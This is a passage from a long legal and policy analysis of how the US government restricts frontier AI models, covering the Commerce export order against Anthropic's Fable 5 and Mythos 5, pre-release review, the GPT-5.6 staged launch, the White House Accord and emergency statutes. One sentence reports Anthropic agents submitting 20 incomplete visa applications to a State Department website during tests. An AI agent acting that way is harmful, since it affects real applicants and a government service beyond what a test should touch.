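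He listed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 separately even though they share an underlying model. This suggests he cared more about controlling access to the two products, which have different safeguards, than about who possesses the weights.

The procedure under section 4817 is also in doubt. Members of Congress pointed to a requirement for interagency review and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology. Commerce could reply that an interim control is meant for cases that can't wait for that process. That answer would be reasonable for a few weeks but less convincing if the control lasted a year.

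### Is a reply to a prompt a release?

For ordinary users, this is the weakest part of the order, because it conflicts with BIS's long-standing opinions on cloud computing.

The government's best reply is the risk of distillation. It could quote Anthropic, which has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract capabilities from its models this way. But because distillation takes so many queries, the risk would justify limits on volume or checks on suspicious accounts much more easily than a ban that stops an ordinary user abroad from asking a single question.

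The government might also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick targeted the models and didn't mention particular answers. Also, an answer the model hasn't written yet offers only potential access to technology, and BIS does not count potential access as a release.

A broad definition of release could hurt Commerce's case. The regulations exempt published technology, and Harvard Law Review considers this a plausible defence for Anthropic. If using Fable reveals its technology, Anthropic had already revealed it to the public on 9 June. Commerce could answer that the exemption requires people to be free to pass the technology on, and no user could pass on Fable's weights. Commerce would probably be right, but its answer would also show that users had received little of the technology.

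The order has a stronger legal basis where it covers foreign employees who work directly with the weights. A judge could have upheld that part alone. But Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 controls in its first concession.

### A worldwide ban under a rule for named countries

The military-intelligence rule concerns specific countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But Lutnick applied it to everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, wherever they lived.

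His best argument is diversion, which the rule expressly covers. A Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a front company or a friend in Canada. Anthropic admitted that it couldn't check nationality, so a ban limited to the named countries would have been easy to evade. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick said in the letter of 26 June that Commerce had evaluated the models' "diversion risks". Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities give the concern a factual basis.

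The same firm says it is unprecedented to use this rule to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce normally uses "is informed" letters to control sales to specific customers. Officials can say that almost any product sold openly online might reach a hostile government, so if that were enough to justify the requirement, the rule's list of countries would have no purpose.

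A court might accept a control that extended beyond the named countries to resellers, or to places where front companies are common. A licence requirement for the British government's cyber-defenders would be harder to defend, because officials could identify them and had little reason to suspect them. The US government would ask the judge to defer to it on national security, and American courts often do. But courts defer more on how serious a risk is than on what "release" means in a regulation.

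### Questions from Congress

On 18 June four House members from both parties sent Lutnick 12 questions, published as the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what evidence Commerce had of a military-intelligence risk and whether it had tested rival models against the same standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem before the order, which is where the public accounts are least clear. They requested a reply by 26 June.

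Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some of these questions at a House hearing on 14 July. He said the order had not gone through an interagency review and that the law didn't require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments help review licence applications, but according to Kessler, BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. That may well be correct for a letter under the military-intelligence rule, but it doesn't fully answer the lawmakers' point about identifying an emerging technology under section 4817.

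Kessler declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House, but S&P Global (2026) quotes him as saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call." He said it was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that CAISI, not BIS, does that kind of assessment.

Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. When a Republican asked about the agency's rules, Kessler replied that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. He also warned developers that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary review process in the June executive order.

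The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026), first published on 31 July and updated in October, takes no position on whether the export order was lawful. It reports criticism that the process for lifting the controls was opaque, and says the shutdown reportedly renewed efforts abroad to rely less on American technology. It also covers the Pentagon dispute and suggests that Congress could investigate, legislate, or wait for an agreement or further legal action, though there has still been no ruling on the export order.

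### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Anthropic chose to negotiate rather than sue. It had filed for a stock market listing on 1 June, and a lawsuit could have kept its best models offline longer than the talks did.

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The American company has employees in Canada and used Fable 5 to build and run its platform. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) reports. It also argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some emergency trade restrictions.

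The controls ended a week after Legion filed its complaint. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

On the day it sent the letter, the government stopped a model that was already on sale, with no hearing, no judge and no published evidence. It could do this because Anthropic controlled access to the models and chose to obey.

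The legal questions will remain open until another developer or customer persists with a lawsuit. A court could uphold the controls on weights and on foreign employees who handle them but reject those on ordinary users. Meanwhile, a developer that gets a similar letter must obey an order that may be unlawful or risk heavy fines and, for a wilful violation, prison.

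## US government review before release

Two weeks after the Commerce Department forced Anthropic's best models offline, the US government asked OpenAI to hold back its next release, and OpenAI agreed without being ordered to. No federal statute requires a developer to submit a model for review before launch. Such reviews rest on testing agreements, an executive order and a framework that the administration has not published.

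US government review before release began in August 2024, when Anthropic and OpenAI promised the US AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body, access to their major models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. Commerce still had a testing agreement with Anthropic when the department shut off the company's models, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. CAISI can tell a developer what its tests found, but it can't delay a launch.

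The White House wanted more review of models before release after April 2026, when Anthropic announced a Mythos model that it considered too dangerous for the public. Trump postponed an order he was due to sign on 21 May, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and others in the industry (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). The draft had given the government 90 days to review a model, IAPP reports, and the order he signed on 2 June gives it up to 30. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the order, as did the Democratic senator Mark Warner, though he told Newsday that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled" in its first year.

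### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), applies to "covered frontier models", which are determined only by their cyber capabilities. A model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered. Officials measure models against a classified benchmark, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on the threshold. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the order gives no compute figure that developers could check for themselves.

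The Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) lead the work. They consult the White House and the Commerce Department. The order doesn't mention CAISI, although the departments do consult its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

These agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The government can have access for up to 30 days before the trusted partners do, though news reports often describe this as 30 days before public release. If a developer plans to give partners a model on 1 May, the government could have it from 1 April. The order sets no limit on how long the partners-only stage may last, so public release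 could come more than 30 days after the government gets access.

The order also doesn't let officials refuse a release. Section 3 says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute, and the order cites none. But section 3 doesn't take away powers that agencies already have under other laws, as Anthropic found ten days later.

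### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month when officials asked it to stagger the launch. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. Stan calls it the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 24 June.

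OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners on 26 June. The company had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

Accounts of the government's role differ. Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's launch announcement says only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it sent a list. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. In the announcement, OpenAI also objected to making "this kind of government access process" the long-term default, saying that it keeps the best tools from users and businesses. Altman publicly introduced the limited launch as "bad news".

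On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. The limited preview lasted about two weeks. OpenAI lost some sales, but the delay, unlike the shutdown of Fable 5, did not take away a tool that people were already using.

Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that GPT-5.6 settled whether the government had singled out Anthropic. Within weeks, officials were also choosing which companies would get early access to future models, according to two unnamed people cited in CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official responded that the White House does not approve private companies' releases.

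### A framework nobody outside can read

The agencies finished the framework on time. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen its details before officials briefed them, and that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms.

Most of what is known about the framework comes from three unnamed sources who spoke to Axios, as relayed by The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026). The framework covers only closed models, which the developer hosts in a secure environment during the 30-day review. Even the developer's own staff have limited use of the model during that time. If this is right, the review applies to models while they are still internal, unlike most other laws.

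The framework's reported exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds, because review before release matters most when nobody can recall the model afterwards. Officials have not explained the exemption. They may have reasoned that American open-weight models were weaker than closed ones, or that restricting publication would invite a First Amendment challenge.

It is also unclear whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments, a question Conner raised in the legal publication Lawfare in October. The answer affects how early allies can look for flaws. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

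In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues more fully that these steps amount to licensing. He writes that no single step creates a licensing system, but together they let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it. The center is a liberal think tank, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, similarly describes the June order as an involuntary preapproval regime presented as a voluntary one.

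A true licensing system also penalises anyone who launches without approval, and there is less evidence that the US system does this. The closest test was Anthropic's dispute with the administration in June. The Atlantic Council reports that an unnamed White House official told Politico the administration had pleaded with the company for hours before turning to export controls. But Fable 5 was already on sale by then, so it is still unknown what would happen to a developer that declined a review and launched anyway.

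It is also unclear how the review has affected later models. According to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), the administration had not disclosed which companies take part. When a company delays a launch or limits it to selected customers, outsiders often can't tell whether the government asked for this or the company chose it. Allen's organisation, Protect Democracy, sued four federal bodies on 1 September to obtain the framework and its legal basis.

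### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration turned to what Trump calls self-policing. On 29 September he and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it.

Each company promised internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee them. The controls should cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, so the Accord is broader than the June order. But the companies did not promise to hold back a model that fails an audit.

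Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that it has no penalties and no supervising agency. It also does not set a common test method or have the government appoint the auditors, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*. The text says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

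The companies met officials on 3 December and accepted some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to form the internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" for the board committee to meet by then. Missing a deadline would not break the law, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed auditors had checked its models.

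The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. According to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the force adopted a charter on 15 October that gives it until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology.

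The Force's leaders have warned AI companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Its first case involved Anthropic, whose agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department website during tests between May and August. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton said officials told the company to help those affected and prevent a repetition. Clayton is considering mandatory incident reports, but El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* points out that the material released with Trump's announcement of the Force gave it no role in enforcing the Accord.

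| Measure | Must a developer comply? | What can follow a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI testing | No, unless it has agreed to | No statutory penalty |
| Executive Order 14409 and its framework | No | No penalty in the order, but export controls remain available |
| Request to stagger GPT-5.6 | No | No stated penalty, but export controls remain available |
| White House Accord | No | No penalty for a missed date, perhaps an FTC case for misleading the public |
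| Instructions from the Super Intelligence Force | No known duty | Action by its leaders' own agencies under existing law |

### When a request becomes coercion

American officials may ask companies for favours and argue hard for them, but they may not use threats to suppress speech that the First Amendment protects. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it thought unfit for young people, asked for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. Police officers then called to ask what they had done about it. The commission had no power to ban books, but the Supreme Court held that its actions were unconstitutional censorship because the distributors had not really been free to refuse.

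The Court applied the same principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's insurance regulator had offered to be lenient about an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this, if true, was unlawful coercion. Judges consider an official's words and tone, the official's power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned consequences.

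The official's power is the easiest of these to show for GPT-5.6, because Lutnick had used export controls against OpenAI's main rival 12 days before he spoke to Altman. The other evidence is weaker, because nobody has published a message threatening OpenAI and the company calls its decision voluntary. A developer asked today to wait would have a better case, since it could cite the export control chief's July warning to companies that skip the voluntary review.

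A developer would also have to show that the government was suppressing speech. A bookseller can show this easily, but no court has decided how far the First Amendment protects the release of a hosted model. Officials would say they were worried about hacking and had no interest in the content of the model's answers. If they made approval depend on how the model answered political questions, the case would look much more like *Bantam Books*.

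The developer could instead argue that the officials had no statutory authority. That argument works against a formal permit requirement but is harder to make against a request, because courts normally review only decisions with legal consequences, and a request formally has none. The June order also states that it creates no rights enforceable in court. Customers could try to sue, as Legion LegalTech did over Fable 5, and OpenAI's public statement would help them prove that the government had caused the delay, but a two-week delay would be over before a judge heard the case.

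### Why companies agree, and what it costs

*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests that companies probably comply because resisting would be worse for them. A two-week delay does a company less harm than an export order that could take a model away from every customer. HSF Kramer likewise describes the framework as voluntary but backed by the threat of export controls. Developers may also want the government's help, since the NSA knows things about cyberattacks that they don't.

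The arrangement has advantages. Officials can act within days on a worrying test result, before anyone is hurt and without proving that anyone broke a rule. They can let 20 partners use a model first and everyone later, instead of shutting it off. Some secrecy also makes sense, because developers could train a model to do well on a published test.

That doesn't justify keeping the whole framework secret. De Mooy accepts that review before release is reasonable and points to encryption, where the government published the key lengths that triggered export controls but kept its own methods classified. Officials could similarly publish the kind of cyber capability that triggers a review and a deadline for finishing it.

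Without public criteria, two companies with equally capable models can't tell whether they are getting equal treatment. In Conner's hypothetical examples, officials choose one political party as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or delay a model while letting through one from a rival company in which the president's family has invested. The secrecy would make such favouritism hard to detect. The James Madison Institute worries that if the government can hold up a laboratory's revenue, it can demand concessions, starting with safety tests and later asking for control over what the model says.

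No published procedure lets a developer appeal if it thinks officials are wrong. It can keep negotiating, or it can launch and see whether officials follow through. More of the framework may become public through Protect Democracy's lawsuit or through Congress, where Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to the industry (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

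## US emergency and defence production powers

A developer can refuse an informal request, and export control law applies only where there is a foreign person or destination. Officials would therefore need another law to stop an American company from serving Americans. They would probably look first at the statutes Congress wrote for wars and emergencies, none of which mentions AI models.

| Statute | What must happen first | Whom an order can bind | Can it stop a model that serves only Americans? |
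|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | The President declares an emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad | Anyone under US jurisdiction who deals in property with a foreign interest | Probably not |
| Defense Production Act | The President considers the order necessary or appropriate for national defence | American companies | Doubtful |
| Communications Act, section 706 | The President proclaims a war, or a threat of war, involving the United States | Operators of wire communication facilities | Only by closing facilities it depends on |
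| Invention Secrecy Act | An agency head finds that disclosing an invention would harm national security | The patent applicant and others who know of the invention | No |
| Atomic Energy Act | No declaration, but the information must be a nuclear secret | Anyone who has it | Only answers that reveal such secrets |

### Sanctions law and the foreign interest

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 is the basis of most US sanctions. The Supreme Court explained in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) that, to use the Act, the President must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy and declare a national emergency. He can then "prevent or prohibit" dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has any interest, and freeze property while officials are still investigating. Wilful violations can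 bring up to 20 years in prison.

A president can easily declare an emergency. Dozens of IEEPA emergencies are still in force, the oldest dating from the Iranian hostage crisis, and Congress in practice needs a veto-proof majority to end one.

For a domestic model, the foreign connection is the harder requirement to meet. The government could argue that foreign spies want to steal the weights, but it would also need to show a foreign interest in the property. Courts have sometimes read that requirement broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze the assets of an Illinois charity, Global Relief Foundation, because foreigners stood to benefit from them. The government might therefore cite a developer's foreign investors. But shareholders don't normally own a company's assets, and a court that treated a small foreign shareholding as sufficient would bring almost every listed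 American company under the Act.

If the model has foreign users, IEEPA is easier to apply but has another limit. The Berman Amendment, which Congress added in 1988 and widened in 1994, bars the President from using IEEPA to regulate imports or exports of "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020 two federal courts relied on the amendment when they blocked the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok.

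Model weights are arguably information in digital form. Answers to prompts are a harder case, because the Treasury's sanctions rules protect only material that exists at the time of the transaction, and a chatbot generates its answers on request. The amendment also has an exception for some exports controlled on national security grounds. That exception refers to an export statute that Congress mostly repealed in 2018, so the government would have to argue that the exception covers today's controls.

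Harvard Law Review found that IEEPA would have been an "even shakier" basis than export control law for the June order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In the government's favour, the Treasury's Russia sanctions already cover certain cloud-based services, so officials have treated remote access as something they can forbid. But the Berman Amendment poses a problem, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

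*Learning Resources* makes a broad reading of IEEPA riskier. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling doesn't directly limit bans, since the Act names prohibition as one of its powers. But the majority described those powers as ways of "sanctioning foreign actors or controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce", a description that doesn't cover a company selling an American model only to Americans.

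### Priority orders, allocation and information

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950 to boost production for the Korean War. Its use does not require a foreign threat or a declared emergency. Under section 101, the President can require a company to fill government orders before those of other customers. For example, a data centre operator with a priority order from the Pentagon would have to run the military's work before that of commercial customers.

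The same section lets the President allocate materials, services and facilities, which means deciding who may use them and for what. To control the general civilian distribution of a material, he must also find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet defence needs without significantly disrupting the market.

Section 705 lets the government demand information through reports, subpoenas and inspections. President Biden used this power in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. The order didn't require anyone to withhold a model. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

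These powers apply to a wide range of work. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* explains that Congress has broadened the Act's definition of national defence over the years, and it now includes protecting critical infrastructure. Dan Farber, an environmental law scholar, writes in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (2026) that the Act seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control". But the penalties are mild. A company that wilfully ignores a section 101 order can be fined up to $10,000, and individuals can be imprisoned for up to a year. The government can also ask a court to order compliance.

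### The threat against Anthropic

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic unless it accepted the Pentagon's terms by that Friday. Anthropic's military contract barred the use of its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the idea by Friday. The administration designated the company a supply-chain risk instead.

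Hegseth wanted to compel Anthropic to supply its technology, not to halt a model. Even that use of the Defense Production Act was legally uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, writes that its legality depends on what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities "cut both ways". An order for a model that Anthropic already sells would be fairly close to an ordinary priority order, but an order to train a new version without safeguards would require the company to make a product it had never offered.

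### Could the Act halt a model?

A priority order tells a company whom to serve first, so it is poorly suited to stopping supply altogether. Allocation is more promising, because the Commerce Department's regulations under the Act provide for "directives", which can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or forbid it to use particular services or facilities. In April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used allocation to hold back exports of masks and gloves, which American hospitals were short of.

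That precedent also shows the weakness of using the Act against a dangerous model. The agency stopped mask exports because the country needed the masks, whereas officials would want nobody to have a dangerous model. The Act's allocation rules are designed for shortages.

The government might try to create a defence need by ordering all the computing power the model runs on for urgent work, such as finding and fixing the flaws the model can exploit. If the work were real, this order would be easier to defend than a plain ban, but the developer could move the model to other servers unless officials took those too.

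Two other provisions could help if the developer were willing to cooperate. Section 707 protects a company from liability for complying with an order under the Act, so customers who lost access would struggle to sue it for damages. Section 708 lets companies make voluntary agreements for national defence with some protection from antitrust law. Trump invoked this section in June 2026 to increase munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Competing AI laboratories might be able to use such an agreement to jointly withhold a dangerous capability, though nobody has tried this.

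### An Act that keeps expiring

The DPA is in force in early December 2026, but most of it expires on 11 December unless Congress acts. The Act has always had an expiry date, and most of its powers lapsed on 30 September 2025 (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse*, 2025). Congress revived them that November and has since extended them for short periods. The latest extension is in section 2004 of H.R. 6500 (Congressional Record, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 September.

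A pending bill would extend the Act by five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Unless Congress passes that bill or another short extension in time, the President will lose the power to issue new priority and allocation orders.

The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes that four sections of the Act don't expire. They include those on liability protection, voluntary agreements and foreign investment. The foreign investment section expressly lets the government prohibit transactions on national security grounds, but only certain ones involving foreign buyers or investors.

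### Communications, patents and nuclear secrets

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close "any facility or station for wire communication", or put it under government control, once he has proclaimed a state or threat of war involving the United States. At first he could close only radio stations, but Congress added wire communication facilities in January 1942, after the attack on Pearl Harbor. The definition of wire communication is broad enough to cover much of the internet's equipment, and arguably parts of a data centre. In 2026 a President could have cited the conflict with Iran as the war. The statute doesn't require the facility to be connected with the war, only that the President consider the closure necessary for national security and defence.

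No President has used section 706 against the internet. The section applies to facilities, so an order to close a data centre could cut off hospitals and banks that also use it, while the developer might restart its model elsewhere. A court would probably be reluctant to extend a 1942 power over telephone and telegraph facilities to one company's software.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 is unlikely to be useful for blocking frontier models. If an agency head considers that disclosing an invention in a patent application would harm national security, the patent office orders the applicant to keep it secret. Developers usually protect weights as trade secrets rather than applying for patents on them. Even if an order covered a patented training method, the developer could probably keep offering a hosted model that didn't reveal the method.

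The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 protects "restricted data", which includes information about the design of nuclear weapons. This information is secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person worked it out without government help. The Attorney General can ask a court to forbid its disclosure, as he did in 1979 over an article about the hydrogen bomb. If a model gave users workable bomb designs, the government could make a strong case for blocking those answers, and perhaps the whole model if its developer couldn't filter them. The Act doesn't cover code for cyberattacks or information about pathogens, and Congress has passed no similar secrecy law for either.

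### What the courts would ask

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him because neither a statute nor the Constitution gave him that power. At the time, the DPA allowed the government to requisition property under certain conditions, but the government hadn't met them. Congress let this requisition power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, so a President today has less statutory power to seize a company's property than Truman had.

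Under the usual test, from Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in *Youngstown*, presidential power is strongest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when Congress has opposed it. A halt to a domestic model would probably fall in the middle group, because Congress has neither granted nor forbidden such a power. A challenger could argue that it belongs in the weakest group, citing the lapsed requisition power.

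The government would therefore rely on a statute, and the company would answer with the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, courts expect clear wording before accepting that Congress has delegated a power of great economic or political importance. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues applied it in the tariff case and rejected an exception for emergency laws. Roberts quoted Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Three other justices reached the same result by an ordinary reading of the text, so no majority relied on the doctrine.

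The government's case could be stronger than it was for the tariffs, because an order against one model would cost far less. But the company would argue that the same reading of the law would let the President stop any AI product in the country. Justice Brett Kavanaugh and the two justices who joined his dissent in the tariff case also wanted an exception for foreign affairs, which wouldn't help the government if the model had no foreign users.

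The remaining obstacle is the First Amendment's strong presumption against prior restraint, an order that forbids speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof of "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation. A test might show that a model could cause terrible damage, but proving that the damage was immediate would be harder if no user had yet tried to cause any.

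Scholars disagree about whether that standard should apply to a chatbot. In *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argue that the First Amendment generally protects what AI systems write, partly because users have a right to receive information. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, replies that the outputs aren't communications from any person with speech rights. Salib's view seems stronger for code that an AI agent runs by itself than for an explanation that someone reads.

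### A dangerous model with no foreign users

Suppose a Texas company with no foreign investors runs a model on its own servers, sells access only to American businesses and employs only US citizens. Government testers find that the model can reliably break into the control systems of power stations, and they think someone will soon use it to do so. No user has committed a crime, and the company refuses to switch the model off.

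A government lawyer would probably try the DPA first. IEEPA would fail for lack of a foreign interest, and section 706 would need a war or the threat of one. The DPA requires neither, and its definition of national defence covers protecting power stations. The lawyer would draft a directive forbidding the company to use its servers for the model, and cite the regulation that mentions orders to stop.

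The company would ask a federal judge to suspend the directive. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue that judges should defer to the executive in emergencies, because officials have better information and can act faster. Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring one of the tariff cases, argues that judges should check for themselves whether an emergency power's conditions are met.

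The judge might well follow the first approach for a few days. If the classified evidence was alarming, she could leave the directive in place while she studied it, since the company could recover from a short shutdown more easily than the country could from a long blackout. After that, the government would probably lose, because it would have to explain which scarce resource it was allocating and for what defence use, when its only aim was to shut the model off.

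The lawyer could also ask the judge for an injunction without relying on any statute. In 1895 the Supreme Court upheld such an injunction against leaders of a railway strike that had stopped the mail. But those strikers were already blocking the trains, while this company has only offered a product that someone might misuse.

The result could change if the company hired a Canadian engineer on a work visa and gave her access to the weights. The Commerce Department could then send an "is informed" letter, but a letter covering only her access would leave the model available to all American customers.

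## Excluding foreign or distrusted models from US markets and government use

Emergency law would do little against a purely American model, but it gives the Commerce Department a standing power over technology from foreign adversaries, which it can use to take a product off the whole US market. Like any customer, the government can also refuse to buy or use a product, which leaves everyone else free to use it. People often call both of these a ban. When Texas "banned" the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025, it did so only on government-issued devices, and Texans could still use it on their own phones.

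### From referral to prohibition

President Trump issued Executive Order 13873 in May 2019 under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The Commerce Department's rules under the order, in 15 C.F.R. part 791, cover information and communications technology and services, including software. A dedicated office in the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has administered them since 2022.

The rules apply only to technology made or supplied by someone whom a foreign adversary owns or controls, or who is subject to its jurisdiction or direction, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain; Corrections*. China and Russia both count as foreign adversaries. DeepSeek meets this condition because it is subject to Chinese jurisdiction. Commerce would still have to show that the transaction poses an undue or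 unacceptable risk to the United States or its people, but not that Beijing had ever interfered with DeepSeek's models.

Commerce can open a case on its own initiative or after a referral from another agency. Officials review the transaction, consult other agencies and issue an Initial Determination, which proposes a prohibition or conditions. The company normally has 30 days to respond and can offer safeguards. After further consultation, Commerce issues a Final Determination that prohibits the transaction or permits it, with or without conditions. The normal time limit is 180 days, but Commerce can extend it.

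Commerce announced its first Final Determination, against the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky, on 20 June 2024, according to Squire Patton Boggs (2024). Kaspersky's American subsidiary had to stop new sales in July and updates at the end of September. Other companies could no longer resell the software or build it into their own products. Existing users could legally keep using it, but antivirus software quickly loses its value without updates, whereas downloaded model weights would keep working.

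Commerce can also write a rule for a whole class of technology. It proposed one for connected vehicles in 2024 (Morgan Lewis, *Securing the ICTS Supply Chain*, 2024) and in January 2025 finalised a ban on certain Chinese and Russian hardware and software in cars. With a similar rule for AI models, officials wouldn't need a separate case against each developer.

### The TikTok statute

Congress dealt with TikTok differently, by passing a statute in April 2024. It bars app stores and internet hosting companies from distributing or maintaining an app that a foreign adversary controls, unless the app's owner sells it. A company that violates the statute can face a penalty of up to $5,000 per American user, or $10 billion for an app with 2 million American users.

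On 17 January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law as applied to TikTok. The justices assumed that the law burdened free speech and applied a test similar to the one in *Junger v. Daley*. They accepted the government's aim of stopping China from collecting data on 170 million American users, and stressed that their ruling was narrow. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement, and an American-led joint venture took over TikTok's US business in January 2026.

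The statute names TikTok and its owner ByteDance. The President can add other apps, but only if they have more than a million monthly users and let users see content that other users have created. A chatbot that answers one person in private doesn't meet the second condition. Britain's Online Safety Act has a similar gap. The statute does cover a chatbot run by ByteDance, because it applies to the company's apps whether or not they have social features.

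| How Americans use a Chinese model | Commerce's foreign-adversary rules | TikTok statute |
|---|---|---|
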